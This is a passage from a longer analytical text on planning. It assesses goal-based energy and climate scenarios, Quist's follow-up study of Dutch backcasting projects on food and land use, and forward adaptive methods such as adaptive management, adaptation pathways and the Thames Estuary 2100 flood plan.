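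The article may still have influenced events by changing people's minds. Craig and colleagues report a survey in which nearly 200 energy experts graded energy studies. Experts who favoured growth and nuclear power gave Lovins's work an E for quality, the lowest grade, but an A for influence. Experts who shared his environmental concerns gave it an A− for both. President Carter invited Lovins to the White House and later said the article had helped him form his energy policy. Some of the savings may therefore be due to the scenario itself, but nobody has separated its effect from that of expensive oil.

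### Goals that people have forgotten

Lovins's scenario is famous partly because its total came true. Judging whether starting from a goal produces good plans also requires looking at goals that failed or were forgotten.

The best-known failure was Project Independence, which President Nixon announced within a month of the 1973 embargo. He promised to reduce American oil imports to zero by 1980. Craig and colleagues, one of whom worked in Washington at the time, say the graph presented with the plan had little or no analysis behind it. Some energy experts predicted almost at once that the plan would fail, and imports were higher in 1980 than in 1973.

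Project Independence had an end state and a 1980 deadline, but nobody seems to have worked back from them before the announcement. About half of America's oil fuelled cars. Lovins estimated that the country replaces its car fleet about twice every 25 years, so many cars already on the road in 1973 would still be burning petrol in 1980. This simple calculation would have cast doubt on the deadline.

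*Consensus Forecast of U.S. Energy Supply and Demand to the Year 2000* (Lane, 1977) describes several studies done after the president set the goal in his speech. In May 1974 a task force of the National Academy of Engineering expected imports to rise from 6.6 million barrels a day to 8 or 9 million by 1977 or 1978. It doubted that ending imports was desirable, or possible even by 1985. In November, a year after the speech, the government's own *Project Independence Report* found that domestic supply could meet demand in 1985 if oil cost 11 dollars a barrel and people saved energy. The president's target date was five years earlier.

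Lane's survey also helps address selective memory, because he compiled it before anyone knew the outcome. Besides forecasts, it includes scenarios describing what their makers thought the country ought to do. The table compares six of these scenarios, and Lovins's, with the roughly 99 quads of energy the country actually used in 2000.

| Scenario | What it was meant to achieve | Quads in 2000 | Difference from actual use |
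|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Foundation, zero energy growth (1974) | Stop growth in energy use without stopping economic growth | 100 | +1% |
| Lovins, soft path (1976) | Efficiency and small-scale renewables | 95 | −4% |
| Ford Foundation, technical fix (1974) | Save energy without changing the quality of life | 118 | +19% |
| Council on Environmental Quality (1974) | Halve the growth in energy use by conservation | 121 | +22% |
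| NASA and Auburn University (1973) | Use energy rationally, with growth slowing to 1% a year | 132 | +34% |
| Edward Teller (1975) | Save energy and expand domestic fuels and nuclear power | 170 | +72% |
| Westinghouse (1973–74) | Replace oil and gas with nuclear power and coal, and end their import | 200 | +102% |

Two of the seven scenarios came within 5 per cent of the actual total. The other five were too high, and the two least accurate missed by as much as the ordinary forecasts did. So starting from a goal did not make a scenario's total accurate. The closest scenarios assumed large energy savings, and those that aimed mainly to increase domestic supply did worst.

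The Ford Foundation's zero-growth scenario was closer than Lovins's and came out two years earlier. Yet Lovins cites a scholarly review as finding that, of dozens of studies from the mid-1970s, only his article accurately foresaw the total. Lane left the Ford scenario out of his average of the conservation-minded forecasts. He described it as a real break with the accustomed American way of life, but the country reached almost the same figure without deciding to make that break. Like Lovins's scenario, the Ford scenario was less accurate for other years. It put energy use in 1990 at 95 quads, when actual use was about 82.

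This is a small sample from one country, and the plans covered more than total energy use. For example, Westinghouse wanted to cut oil and gas use to a third, but those fuels still supplied 63 per cent of the country's energy in 2000.

Later scenarios for renewables have often missed by more than Lovins did. Smil checks a 1980 scenario by Sørensen, which had renewables supplying 49 per cent of American energy by 2005, including 5 per cent from wind and 11 per cent from photovoltaic panels. The actual shares were 0.04 per cent for wind and 0.08 per cent for panels. In 2008 Al Gore said the United States could repower its whole electricity supply in a decade. Seven years later, renewables produced 14 per cent of the country's electricity, by Lovins's figures. These plans had far less influence on how people think of goal-based planning than Lovins's scenario, whose total was right.

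### How the world lost the 1.5°C goal

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments agreed to try to limit global warming to 1.5°C above preindustrial levels. Energy modellers built scenarios from such limits by working out how quickly the use of each fuel would have to change to meet them. In *Global Energy Outlook 2026*, published by Resources for the Future, Raimi, Joiner and colleagues (2026) conclude that the 1.5°C goal is no longer plausible. Global temperatures in the last three years averaged between 1.44°C and 1.55°C above preindustrial levels, and emissions are still growing.

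To show how this happened, Raimi and colleagues examine older climate scenarios from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. The 2012 and 2015 scenarios aimed to keep warming below 2°C, so they were less demanding than the 1.5°C goal.

| Source | What the 2012 and 2015 scenarios required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | Use falls by about 2% a year | Use reached a record in 2024 |
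| Oil | Use falls by 0.6% to 1% a year | Use kept growing |
| Natural gas | Use may rise slowly | Use kept growing |
| Solar | 2,200 terawatt-hours by 2035 (2012 scenario) | 2,100 terawatt-hours in 2024 |
| Wind | About 2,400 terawatt-hours by 2025 | 2,500 terawatt-hours in 2024 |

Solar power was almost eleven years ahead of the scenario, and wind was on schedule, but coal and oil use did not shrink as planned. In 2024 wind and solar supplied more than half of the growth in the world's electricity generation, but output from coal and gas also grew. New sources mostly added to the old ones rather than replacing them. The same thing had happened with Lovins's plan, though with far less renewable energy. The climate scenarios needed solar farms to be built and coal mines to close, but a company can build a solar farm without anyone else agreeing to close a mine.

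Missing these early reductions made the later ones much steeper. Warming depends roughly on the total amount of carbon dioxide emitted, so a temperature limit sets a budget for future emissions. If emissions fall by a constant fraction r each year, all future emissions add up to about 1/r years' worth at today's rate. A budget of n years' worth therefore requires r to be about 1/n. With 40 years' worth left, emissions must fall by about 2.5 per cent a year. If the world emits at the same rate for another 20 years, the required fall rises to about 5 per cent a year, and after 10 more years it reaches about 10 per cent.

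Later scenarios require coal use to fall faster. In the IEA's scenarios of 2012 and 2015, it fell by about 2 per cent a year. By 2020, the IEA's scenario for the same 2°C limit required more than 5 per cent a year. Scenarios that reach net zero emissions by 2050, from the oil company bp in 2020 and the IEA in 2025, require more than 8 per cent, partly because their goal is stricter. The largest fall in coal use in any year this century was 3 per cent. The IEA's net zero scenario also requires total energy-related carbon dioxide emissions to fall by 13.4 per cent a year until 2050. In 2020, when the pandemic shut down much of the world economy, they fell by 5 per cent.

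This does not show that the IEA's 2012 scenarios were infeasible when published. A 2 per cent annual fall in coal use was modest, and governments did not try hard enough to find out whether they could achieve it. They were not bound by the scenarios in the way Britain is bound by its carbon budgets. Raimi and colleagues observe that many leaders have since put secure and affordable energy ahead of the climate.

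Ordinary outlooks were no more reliable than the goal-based scenarios over this period. Over ten years, the IEA's projections for American coal power in 2035 ranged from 1,740 terawatt-hours down to 29, depending on when it made them and which policies it assumed. Long-term outlooks also underestimated how quickly solar power would become cheap, so a government that had planned from forecasts instead of the climate scenarios would also have been badly wrong about solar power.

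But the climate goal, unlike Lovins's, can become unreachable while people are still working towards it, which matters to anyone who plans backward. Each year of emissions uses up part of what a limit on warming allows. The United States could still reach an energy system like Lovins's in 2060, and most of its benefits would only be late.

Some modellers have kept the 1.5°C target by allowing warming to exceed it temporarily. In the IEA's 1.5°C scenario from 2025, warming exceeds 1.6°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. Raimi and colleagues accept that such an overshoot is technically possible, but many ambitious scenarios rely on removing carbon dioxide from the air on a scale that would compete for land and water. Two other organisations reproduced 1.5°C scenarios from earlier years. Raimi and colleagues leave all three organisations' 1.5°C scenarios out of their main comparisons because a path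 that starts from outdated emissions gives planners little guidance about what to do next.

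## What backcasting projects led to ten years later

Lovins published his scenario in a magazine and had to hope that others would act on it. The Dutch Sustainable Technology Development programme, which set the twentyfold efficiency target, brought in companies, ministries and researchers while it was still developing its visions. Quist later studied what had become of three Dutch projects of this kind, two from the programme and one from SusHouse, the European household project that the programme inspired.

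The subtitle of Quist's thesis includes "the impact after 10 years", and in the abstract he gives the interval as seven to ten years. That is roughly right for two of the projects, but the household project had ended only about five years before his interviews.

### How Quist looked for effects

Quist listed about 25 Dutch backcasts that involved several kinds of organisation. He chose three about food, covering new protein foods, household nutrition and farmland. In 2004 and 2005 he interviewed participants and outside experts, and he read project documents, later reports and websites. He looked for effects in research, business, government and the public domain, which includes campaign groups.

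An activity counted as follow-up if it grew directly out of the project and involved some of the same people, and as spin-off if the project had only influenced it. For each activity, Quist recorded what people were doing, who they were and who paid. He also looked for changes in rules and habits.

This standard is generous, since a research grant counts as an effect even if meat consumption doesn't fall. It was probably the only practical one, because the visions were set decades ahead. Quist did reject some possible effects. For example, he excluded a European food delivery project that shared people and ideas with the household project, because someone who had worked on both denied the connection.

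### A plan to replace 40 per cent of Dutch meat

The protein project ran from 1993 to 1996 and cost about 2 million euros. Its organisers thought people would eat less meat if companies offered equally attractive products made from plants or microbes. Some members of the national agricultural research council opposed even studying the idea. They dropped their opposition after the organisers changed the name from "alternative protein sources" to "Novel Protein Foods", which sounded more neutral.

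Three ministries and three companies, including Unilever, paid for the project. Nine research groups did the work, and Hans Linsen, a former director of Unilever Research in the Netherlands, managed it. Consumer groups, environmental groups and a supermarket chain came to workshops but had little influence. Some participants wanted to discuss eating less meat or shrinking the meat industry, but the project did not allow for that discussion.

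The researchers compared possible products on paper, without making any, and narrowed them down to seven, from sources such as peas, lupins and mould. They calculated that these would burden the environment 10 to 30 times less than pork. In the project's vision, such foods would replace 5 per cent of Dutch meat by 2005 and 40 per cent by 2035. *Backcasting for sustainable futures and system innovations* (Quist, 2007), a lecture, gives 2040 as the date for the 40 per cent target.

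The 40 per cent goal seems to have come partly from a forecast. Experts expected processed products, such as sausages, mince and the meat in ready meals, to grow from 45 to 75 per cent of the meat market. The project estimated that new proteins could take half of this segment, or 37.5 per cent of the whole market, and none of the market for steaks. If processed products had stayed at 45 per cent, the same reasoning would have given a goal of about 22 per cent.

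The team did its backcasting late, after most of the analysis. Its route to the goal came partly from reasoning backward from the goal and partly from projecting forward, and Quist, a team member, later found it difficult to separate the two. So even the effects that clearly came from this project cannot all be credited to backward reasoning.

### What the protein project set going

The largest research effort to follow was Profetas, a programme on plant proteins that ran from 1999 to 2004. In 1995 the Dutch research council NWO wanted to fund multidisciplinary research on an environmental problem. Leo Jansen, who chaired the technology programme, was in the small group that discussed topics, and the group suggested building on his programme's results. Profetas received about 3 million guilders, or roughly 1.5 million euros, for 15 doctoral and postdoctoral projects. Linsen chaired its committee.

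Profetas dropped the goal of 40 per cent and concentrated on the green pea. It studied whether a partial move from animal to plant protein made sense for rich countries in general. One account of its results suggested that the Dutch should eat a third less protein, get another third from plants and get the last third from extensively produced meat. This is closer to what the dissatisfied workshop participants had wanted to discuss than to the project's vision.

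Three of the five companies in Profetas left before the programme ended, because of takeovers and changes of strategy. Outside the programme, the chemicals company DSM developed a protein made from mould, at first with a research institute and the meat producer Boekos. DSM postponed the launch at the end of 2004 because a price war between supermarkets had made meat too cheap to compete with.

The best-known product was Valess, a meat substitute that the dairy company Campina launched in 2005 with a 3 million euro marketing campaign. Quist calls it a spin-off in his lecture, but the evidence in his thesis is weak. An independent cook invented Valess and sold the patent to Campina. The company had sent someone to the project's first workshop, but Quist could not confirm a connection. Valess is also made from milk, while the project's vision was about non-animal protein.

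The government's interest did not last. The environment ministry found the project's results too academic for policy and promoted existing vegetarian products instead. In 2001 it handed responsibility for food to the agriculture ministry, which worried about competition for the meat industry. By 2006 the agriculture ministry held that government could not dictate a change in the protein people eat.

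Sales of meat alternatives were growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year, but their share was still below 5 per cent, according to Quist. The country had therefore missed the first milestone, even counting products unrelated to the project. The final goal was still possible. For example, a share of 2.5 per cent in 2006 would reach 40 per cent around 2035 if it grew by 10 per cent a year. But few markets grow at a steady rate for three decades, and Quist's figures end in 2006, too early to tell whether this one would.

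### Farms and kitchens

The land-use project aimed to get farmers to combine agriculture with nature, recreation, drinking water or energy on the same land. It ran until 1997, and its test area was Winterswijk, a region of small-scale farming in the east of the country. The province of Gelderland then took over and contributed money and staff time worth about 5 million euros. Even with this support, raising the rest of the follow-up programme's funding took two years.

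Farmers put some of the plans into practice. Fourteen farmers grew fodder among a wider range of wild plants, and eight farmers and landowners combined fruit, nuts and mushrooms with timber and grazing. Other plans stalled. Farmers were going to collect and filter rainwater for a water company, but it was unclear whether the company would pay or who owned the water. Engineers designed a pig shed that would cut emissions by 90 per cent. Then swine fever broke out, the local farmer decided not to invest, and the company Nutreco built a cheaper and less ambitious version elsewhere.

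The project also helped to change a planning rule, a less common result than a grant. Plans for rural areas usually kept farming and nature apart, but a new plan for the eastern part of Winterswijk encouraged landowners to combine them. Planners in several other regions also used the project's method. But the project had little influence in national networks on farming and land use, where some people thought outsiders had imposed it on the region.

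The household project produced three visions of how people might eat in 2050. One relied on intelligent kitchens, another on eating out and food services, and the third on local food. Participants liked them, and three groups wrote proposals for further work. Funders rejected all three proposals, although one was shortlisted, and the groups broke up. New owners took over Boekos and the kitchen manufacturer Atag, the two companies most likely to have continued the work, and sustainability stopped being a priority at both. The project's method stayed in use longer than its visions, mainly in university courses and research.

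### Why two projects led to more than the third

Quist concludes that follow-up may occur but is not automatic. Where it did occur, it stayed in niches, such as a research programme or a few farms. The wider food system carried on as before, and Quist's lecture lists "regime change" as "not (yet)" having occurred.

He also asks what made the difference between the projects.

| | Protein foods | Land use | Household nutrition |
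|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the project | €2 million | €2 million | €200,000 |
| Visions | One | One | Three |
| Backing from top management | Yes | Yes | No |
| People who championed the vision | Two | Two | None |
| Main aim | Follow-up | Follow-up | Developing the method |
| Most money that any one group of later activities raised | €5–10 million | €5–10 million | Under €100,000 |

Quist infers from this that it helps to have a single vision, protection from the top and a champion. These are sensible suggestions, but the household project differed from the others in all of these ways at once, and it had a tenth of their money. Three visions might have worked well with 2 million euros. Quist accepts that he cannot rank the factors from his cases.

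Two of Quist's three cases succeeded, but this doesn't show how often backcasting succeeds, because he chose them partly because he already knew that they differed in follow-up. Only two projects on his list of Dutch backcasts have the top mark for follow-up, and he picked both. The list gives a better idea of the usual result. Of the 12 projects in the technology programme's first round, four are listed with considerable follow-up, two with little or none, and six with question marks.

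### Ten plans for adapting to climate change

In a later evaluation of more cases, *Advancing participatory backcasting for climate change adaptation planning using 10 cases* (2023), van der Voorn, Quist and colleagues compare ten studies from Africa, Europe and North America that used backcasting or similar methods to plan for climate change. They judge each study on four dimensions: inputs and setting, process and methods, results, and impact.

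They mainly recommend that such studies add more advanced models of the systems in question, robust elements, ways to switch between or combine pathways, and more participation by marginal groups. They also want organisers to help practitioners and decision makers use the results. This suggests that the difficulty Quist found in the Netherlands of turning a finished study into action is more general.

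In *Walking together by asking questions*, Saglietti, Holmén and Holmberg (2026) reviewed 118 articles on backcasting and on "prefiguration", in which activists try to live now as they would in the society they want. They compared the ideas behind the two and suggested combining them, partly to narrow the gap between knowing and doing. They did not measure whether backcasts changed anything.

### What the evidence can and cannot credit to backcasting

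There is good evidence that the projects led to new networks. Jansen and Linsen went on from the protein project to Profetas, and the steering group in Winterswijk decided to continue and found a province to take the lead. Quist also found no substantial research abroad that combined disciplines as Profetas did. This is the closest his study comes to a comparison group, and it makes it more likely that the protein project changed what Dutch researchers worked on.

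There is also fair evidence of a shared direction. People who joined later, and had never taken part in the protein project, told Quist that better alternatives to meat would matter in future diets, though they did not keep the project's numerical target. The direction was loose enough for companies to see it as a business opportunity and vegetarians to see it as a step towards a society without meat.

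The evidence on products is weaker, because food companies had their own reasons to enter the market. Nestlé, Heinz and Kraft added meat alternatives to their ranges in these years, often by buying other companies. Some small Dutch producers told Quist's interviewees, or showed by their actions, that they were simply pursuing their own business.

Quist also had ties to the projects he was evaluating. He had been a junior member of the protein team, had run the household project and had published an earlier study of the land-use project. This gave him access and detailed knowledge, and he reports the failure of his own project plainly. But many of his interviewees had given time to these projects and had reason to think it was well spent. Quist also co-wrote the ten-case evaluation, so it is not a fully independent check on his conclusions.

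None of this work can show that a backcast changed a national outcome. To show that the protein project reduced Dutch meat consumption, researchers would have to compare the Netherlands over several decades with similar countries that had no such project, and account for prices, animal diseases and changing tastes. The effect of a project costing 2 million euros might well be too small to detect this way.

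The account of how a few dozen participants would change a whole country also has a gap. Pesch and Quist (2010), in *Sustainable Innovation Backcasting and Participatory Decision Making*, ask how learning inside such a group leads people outside it to behave differently. They add that backcasts need influential participants, who tend to depend most on existing arrangements. The agriculture ministry fits this description. It helped pay for both the protein project and Profetas, then left the matter to the market.

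## How to carry out a forward adaptive plan

Two procedures for forward adaptive planning are widely used. Adaptive management suits recurring decisions, such as how far to lower the water in a pond each spring. Dynamic adaptive policy pathways suit large works that last for decades, such as sea defences.

Planners need an objective for both backcasting and forward adaptive planning. Williams, Szaro and Shapiro (2009), in *Adaptive Management*, a guide for the US Department of the Interior, list nine questions for managers to ask before they begin. Managers who cannot state their objectives explicitly should use another method.

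Forward planners usually leave the end state and the route open, although some recent versions of the method add a backcast. For example, a region might aim to have no more than one water shortage in ten years. It could do this by storing more water or by growing crops that need less, and the two landscapes would look very different.

### The adaptive management cycle

*Adaptive management of natural resources* (Williams, 2011) divides the procedure into a set-up phase and a repeating phase. During set-up, managers and the people affected agree on objectives, list the available actions, build models of the system and design the monitoring. In the repeating phase, the managers choose an action, monitor what happens, compare it with the models' predictions and choose again.

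Forward adaptive planning differs from ordinary trial and error because managers use models to write down beforehand what each rival theory predicts. Every result is then evidence for one theory or another. Williams lists four sources of uncertainty: changes in the environment, imperfect measurements, imperfect control over what people do, and disagreement about how the ecosystem works. The method is mainly meant to reduce the last of these.

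Suppose the managers of a wildlife refuge lower the water in a pond each spring to expose mud where shorebirds feed. They call a year good if at least 1,000 birds stop there. They have always lowered the water late, and 45 per cent of years have been good. Some staff think lowering it early would make 60 per cent of years good. Others think the mud would dry out too soon and only 20 per cent of years would be good.

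At first the managers give each theory a 50 per cent chance of being right. They lower the water early, and the year is good. This result was three times as likely under the optimists' theory as under the pessimists', so the odds move from 1:1 to 3:1, and confidence in the optimists' theory rises to 75 per cent. A second good year would raise it to 90 per cent. If the first year had been bad, confidence would have fallen to 33 per cent, because the pessimists gave a bad year an 80 per cent chance and the optimists gave it only 40.

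Both theories may be wrong, and the managers may come to care about something besides shorebirds. Williams therefore has them return to the set-up phase from time to time to reconsider the objectives and models. This partly addresses Holling's point that goals change.

### Learning by accident and on purpose

In passive adaptive management, managers do whatever looks best at the moment and learn from the result. In the active form, they choose actions partly for what they expect to learn. *Adaptive management where are we now*, a review of conservation journals, found a good deal of confusion between the two.

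At the refuge, the timing of lowering the water determines whether managers can test the two theories against each other. Lowering it early has a 60 per cent chance of producing a good year under one theory and a 20 per cent chance under the other, so managers with equal confidence in both would expect 40 per cent. Lowering it late has a 45 per cent chance under either theory, so passive managers would keep doing that. They could count birds carefully for thirty years and still not know which theory was right, because both predict the same result.

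Active managers would try the early date for one spring, expecting it to do five percentage points worse than the late date. If the year is bad, they go back to the late date. If it is good, which has a 40 per cent chance, they become more confident in the early date and expect 50 per cent from it, five points more than from the late one. The trial therefore brings an average gain of two points in each later year, which makes up for the initial loss in about two and a half years. This makes the trial sensible for a refuge with decades ahead of it, but hardly for one that is about to close.

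*Passive and active adaptive management* (Williams, 2011) uses a similar refuge to compare the two forms by their objectives, costs and rates of learning. Managers with several ponds could lower some early and others late in the same spring. With a single pond, they have to compare different years, and a wet spring could mislead them. Even the passive form takes patience. Williams and colleagues warn that adaptive management is more likely to produce slow results at high cost than the quick, low-cost results many people expect.

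### Drawing a map of pathways

A city can't try out a flood barrier for a year the way a refuge can try an early date for one spring. For decisions that can't be tested first, *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out ten steps assembled from two earlier methods.

Planners first set measurable objectives. They then check where present arrangements would fall short across a range of possible futures, and list actions that could help. For each action, they identify the "adaptation tipping point", the conditions under which it would stop meeting the objective, and estimate the "sell-by date", when those conditions would arrive. If the tipping point is a certain sea level, a faster rise brings the sell-by date forward but leaves the tipping point unchanged. Having tipping points that don't depend on the scenario was a practical advantage in the Netherlands,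 where new climate scenarios had forced planners to update their existing plans.

Next, the planners work out what could follow each action and draw the options as a map like that of an underground railway. Each line is an action, with transfer stations where planners can switch to another line and a terminal where the action stops working. They strike out sequences that make no sense, score the remaining routes for cost and side effects, and pick a few. The finished plan lists the actions to take now, the preparations to make now so that later options stay open, and the actions to postpone until evidence shows they are needed.

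Haasnoot and colleagues tried this on the IJsselmeer, a large Dutch lake that stores fresh water. They defined success as no floods for a century, no harm to nature, and a water shortage about once in ten years. They estimated that present arrangements would be enough for about 30 years, and that small improvements would add another ten. After that, the government could store more water by raising the lake in spring, or farmers could switch to crops that tolerate drought and salt. People who favour strong government, environmental protection or free markets would prefer different routes, but all of them could start by using water more efficiently, so the Dutch could do something useful before agreeing on the future of the delta. Few people object to saving water, however, and agreement may be harder where the first step is expensive.

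The case was an illustration, and many of its dates came from expert judgement. Later model runs indicated that the pathways fitted a much stricter objective, which allows a shortage only once in 100 years. If a shortage is acceptable once in ten years, present arrangements might last about 50 years instead of 30. Planners therefore can't put dates in the plan until they know the objective, but policymakers sometimes prefer to keep it vague.

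The last design step is to choose signposts and triggers. A signpost is a quantity that planners monitor to see whether the plan still works, and a trigger is the value at which they must take a decision agreed in advance. A good signpost changes steadily enough for planners to detect a trend. The area of farmland and the crops on it change slowly, whereas peak river flows vary so much from year to year that it is hard to detect a change in climate from them.

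The signpost also has to track whatever would end the current policy. Maven's Notebook's *Using an adaptation pathways approach to explore the solution space* reports a talk by Andrew Warren, who worked on a plan with an Australian water utility. His team expected growing volumes of sewage sludge to be the problem. Early discussions showed that the utility was more worried about a rule change that would stop it from spreading sludge on land. Measuring the volume of sludge would not have warned the utility of such a change.

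### When to decide about a sea wall

Suppose a town has a wall that will protect it until the sea has risen 50 centimetres above today's level, and replacing the wall takes 15 years. The town has to decide to replace the wall early enough to finish before the sea reaches that limit. If L is the wall's limit, r the yearly rise and t the number of years needed to replace the wall, the trigger for the decision is a rise of L − r × t.

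At 8 millimetres a year, the sea rises 12 centimetres during the 15 years of construction, so the decision is due at 38 centimetres, which the sea would reach in about 47 years. At 16 millimetres a year, it rises 24 centimetres during construction, so the decision is due at 26 centimetres, in about 16 years. Doubling the pace cuts the time left to decide by two thirds rather than by half, because construction still takes 15 years.

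A council that fixes its trigger at 38 centimetres and ignores the rate of sea-level rise could start building too late. If the sea were rising by 16 millimetres a year when it reached that level, it would pass the limit of the existing wall seven and a half years later, with the new wall half finished. So the council needs two signposts, the level of the sea and its rate of rise, and should recalculate the trigger whenever its estimate of the rate changes. Even then it may get little warning. If the rate doubles when the sea has risen 20 centimetres, the trigger drops to 26 centimetres, and the sea will reach it in under four years. The council may need longer than that to be sure that the rate has changed, so it has to use projections as well as measurements.

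It can also shorten the lead time. If buying the land and preparing the design beforehand cut the work to eight years, the decision would be due at about 44 centimetres at the slower pace and 37 at the faster one.

Each possible replacement has its own trigger:

| What replaces the wall | Time needed | Decision due at 8 mm a year | Decision due at 16 mm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A higher wall | 15 years | 38 cm | 26 cm |
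| A tidal barrier | 30 years | 26 cm | 2 cm |
| Moving homes to higher ground | 40 years | 18 cm | Already too late |

If the council waits until 38 centimetres, a higher wall will be the only choice left. At the slower pace, the council faces its first decision at 18 centimetres, when it must either start moving homes or accept that it can no longer move them all in time.

The same subtraction gave the last date for selling boilers in the heating backcast. Forward planners also reason backward, but over a shorter period and from a failure they want to avoid. Because they don't know when that failure would happen, they tie the decision to a sea level instead of a year.

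### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

London has had a forward adaptive plan for flood risk since 2012. The Environment Agency, the public body that manages flood risk in England, drew it up with its partners. The Thames estuary has 330 kilometres of walls and embankments, as well as the Thames Barrier, a set of gates in east London that closes to keep out storm tides.

The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* describes seven options for when the barrier no longer gives enough protection, which the Agency expects around 2070. It could upgrade the barrier, with or without areas of marsh to store flood water, or build a new one at either of two places downstream. The other three options add locks and a second set of gates, so that a barrier could shut out many ordinary high tides too. Whichever it chooses, it will also have to raise the walls in stages. The Agency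 has fixed the heights they must reach and changes only the dates, just as a tipping point stays fixed while its sell-by date changes.

The Environment Agency checks ten indicators every five years and updates the whole plan every ten. One indicator is sea level. According to the Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the sea at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, rose by about 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 millimetres a year from 1990 onward. Other indicators include river flows, the condition of the defences, the number of people at risk and public attitudes to flooding.

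The number of times the barrier closes is an important indicator but hard to use. The Agency wants no more than 50 closures a year on average, because each closure takes time away from maintenance. Higher walls upstream would let it leave the gates open on more high tides, so it has to raise the walls before the average reaches 50. In the year from mid-2013 the barrier closed 50 times. It had closed more than ten times in only two other years, and by 2021 there was no statistically significant increase in closures. A trigger of 50 closures in a single year would have been reached in 2014 because of one exceptional winter. If the Agency waited for a clear trend instead, it might not have time to raise the walls.

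*Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, by Brand and Haigh, describes a model that the Environment Agency used to simulate many possible futures with different combinations of sea-level rise, tidal cycles, storm surges and river flow. Because of the results, the Agency brought forward the deadline for the upstream walls by 15 years. Its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists this among several changes.

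| Task | Deadline in 2012 | Deadline in 2023 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the walls upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 | The Agency expects the barrier to close more often |
| Raise the walls downstream | 2040 | 2040 | Planning takes 10 to 15 years, up from 5 |
| Choose an option for the barrier | 2050 | 2040 | Planning and approval need more time |
| Have that option working | 2070 | 2070 | Nothing |

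The decision about the barrier moved earlier because the lead time grew, as in the sea wall example. The Agency still expects to need the new defences by 2070, but it now allows 30 years to get them in place instead of 20. A plan can therefore need revising even when the sea level changes as expected.

In 2012 the Agency favoured either upgrading the barrier or building a new one at Long Reach. The review found that the options had become more similar in their costs and benefits, so the Agency will keep them all open until 2040. The drawback is that the Agency needs rights to land for every option until it picks one, in an estuary where land is in great demand.

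In the review, the Environment Agency did what a forward plan requires by changing its dates in response to evidence and before a disaster. It has also kept monitoring, and in August 2026 it added a summary of its 15-year review to its main page on the plan, *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023). But the expensive decisions are still ahead, and raising walls will be much harder than changing dates.

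### Why adaptive plans stop adapting

Many planners draw the map but never set up the monitoring. *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation* (Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues, 2024) examined 238 papers, of which 18 identified indicators to monitor and 13 also set trigger values. Some of the papers were reviews or work on methods, so the share among working plans may be higher. Monitoring can also lapse after it starts. The Environment Agency had to cancel its survey of public attitudes during the pandemic, which left a gap in one of its ten indicators.

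Monitoring is of little use if nobody has agreed what to do about the results. Marcus (2011), in *Adaptive Management and ESA Driven Habitat Restoration in the MRG*, argues that monitoring counts as adaptive management only if the people involved link its results to a set of possible actions they defined beforehand.

A plan may set a trigger and an agreed response without obliging anyone to act. The Environment Agency maintains only 12 per cent of the estuary's fixed defences, or 39 per cent by length, and other organisations and landowners maintain the rest. In much of London, an act of 1879 lets the agency repair a neglected wall and charge the owner. Elsewhere it has no express power to make owners carry out maintenance, so the plan depends on their cooperation.

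Haasnoot and colleagues found that few pathways have been carried out in full. They blame planning rules that assume a fixed plan, officials who don't want to leave developers uncertain, and the appeal of short-term profits combined with short political cycles. The law can also limit flexibility. American courts have rejected some adaptive water plans because the agencies did not specify how they would meet their legal duties. Agencies might do better if they wrote down who must act at each trigger and what they must do.

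The Dutch have done more than most to sustain their national water plan, backing it with a law, long-term funding and a commissioner in charge. A group of experts looks for signs of faster climate change, and the government has to reassess the whole plan every six years. This guarantees that somebody will look at the evidence, but the government could still put off a decision.

An early action that seems harmless can also close off a later option. At the IJsselmeer, the government could deal with floods by installing bigger pumps and keeping the lake at its present level, but that would rule out raising it to store more water for dry summers. In the town with the sea wall, a few new houses right behind the wall could take up the ground that a higher wall needs. The council can prevent this by adopting planning rules before anyone wants to build there.

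Waiting can also close off options. When planners on New Zealand's Hutt River showed residents how to spread flood protection over many years, the residents asked for the most drastic step, moving homes and giving the river more room, to be taken early. The money was available then, and they were not sure it would be later.

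## How often adaptive management has been done and what it achieved

Reviewers looking for examples of adaptive management found many plans but few experiments. The best-known counts come from Carl Walters, a fisheries scientist at the University of British Columbia who had helped develop the method with Holling and so had no obvious reason to disparage it.

### Three counts

In *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems*, Walters (1997) reviewed 25 planning exercises he had joined over 20 years. Seven led to fairly large experiments, but only two of those had adequate controls and replication. In two other exercises, the planners could not think of a practical experiment. The remaining 16 either ended without a visible product or never moved beyond refining their models.

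A decade later, Walters (2007), in *Is adaptive management helping to solve fisheries problems?*, put the number of attempts at more than 100, from restoring desert fish to protecting the Great Barrier Reef. He called most of them failures because nobody started an experimental programme. The handful of programmes that did start had serious monitoring problems.

Walters sets a strict standard. He treats "adaptive management" and "experimental management" as synonyms, so he would not count the passive form.

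Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013), in *Adaptive management of biological systems*, searched journals systematically using a broader definition. They looked for six things: goals agreed with stakeholders, at least two options, a rigorous way to interpret the results, action, monitoring, and changes to management in response. They found 1,336 articles on the subject, but only 61 claimed to describe adaptive management in practice. These covered 54 projects, of which 27 gave numerical results. Only 13 compared their results with a model of how the system worked.

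| Review | Attempts or claims | How many met the definition | How many changed management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters, 1997 | 25 planning exercises | 7 ran large experiments, 2 of them well designed | Not counted |
| Walters, 2007 | More than 100 cases | A handful ran experiments | Not counted |
| Westgate and colleagues, 2013 | 54 projects | 13 compared results with a model, and at least 4 of these met all six criteria | At least 5 of the 13 |

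Later writers have made the last count sound worse than it is. A 2025 paper on eradicating rats, *Lessons from an eradication under multiple constraints of an island rat population*, cites it as showing that fewer than 1 per cent of 1,336 studies included monitoring data. That figure seems to come from dividing 13 projects by 1,336 articles, most of which did not claim to describe a project. Thirteen of the 54 projects is 24 per cent, which is still low.

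Westgate and colleagues also acknowledge that they probably missed projects described only in books and technical reports. Another 58 articles described projects that were still being set up, some of which may have gone ahead later.

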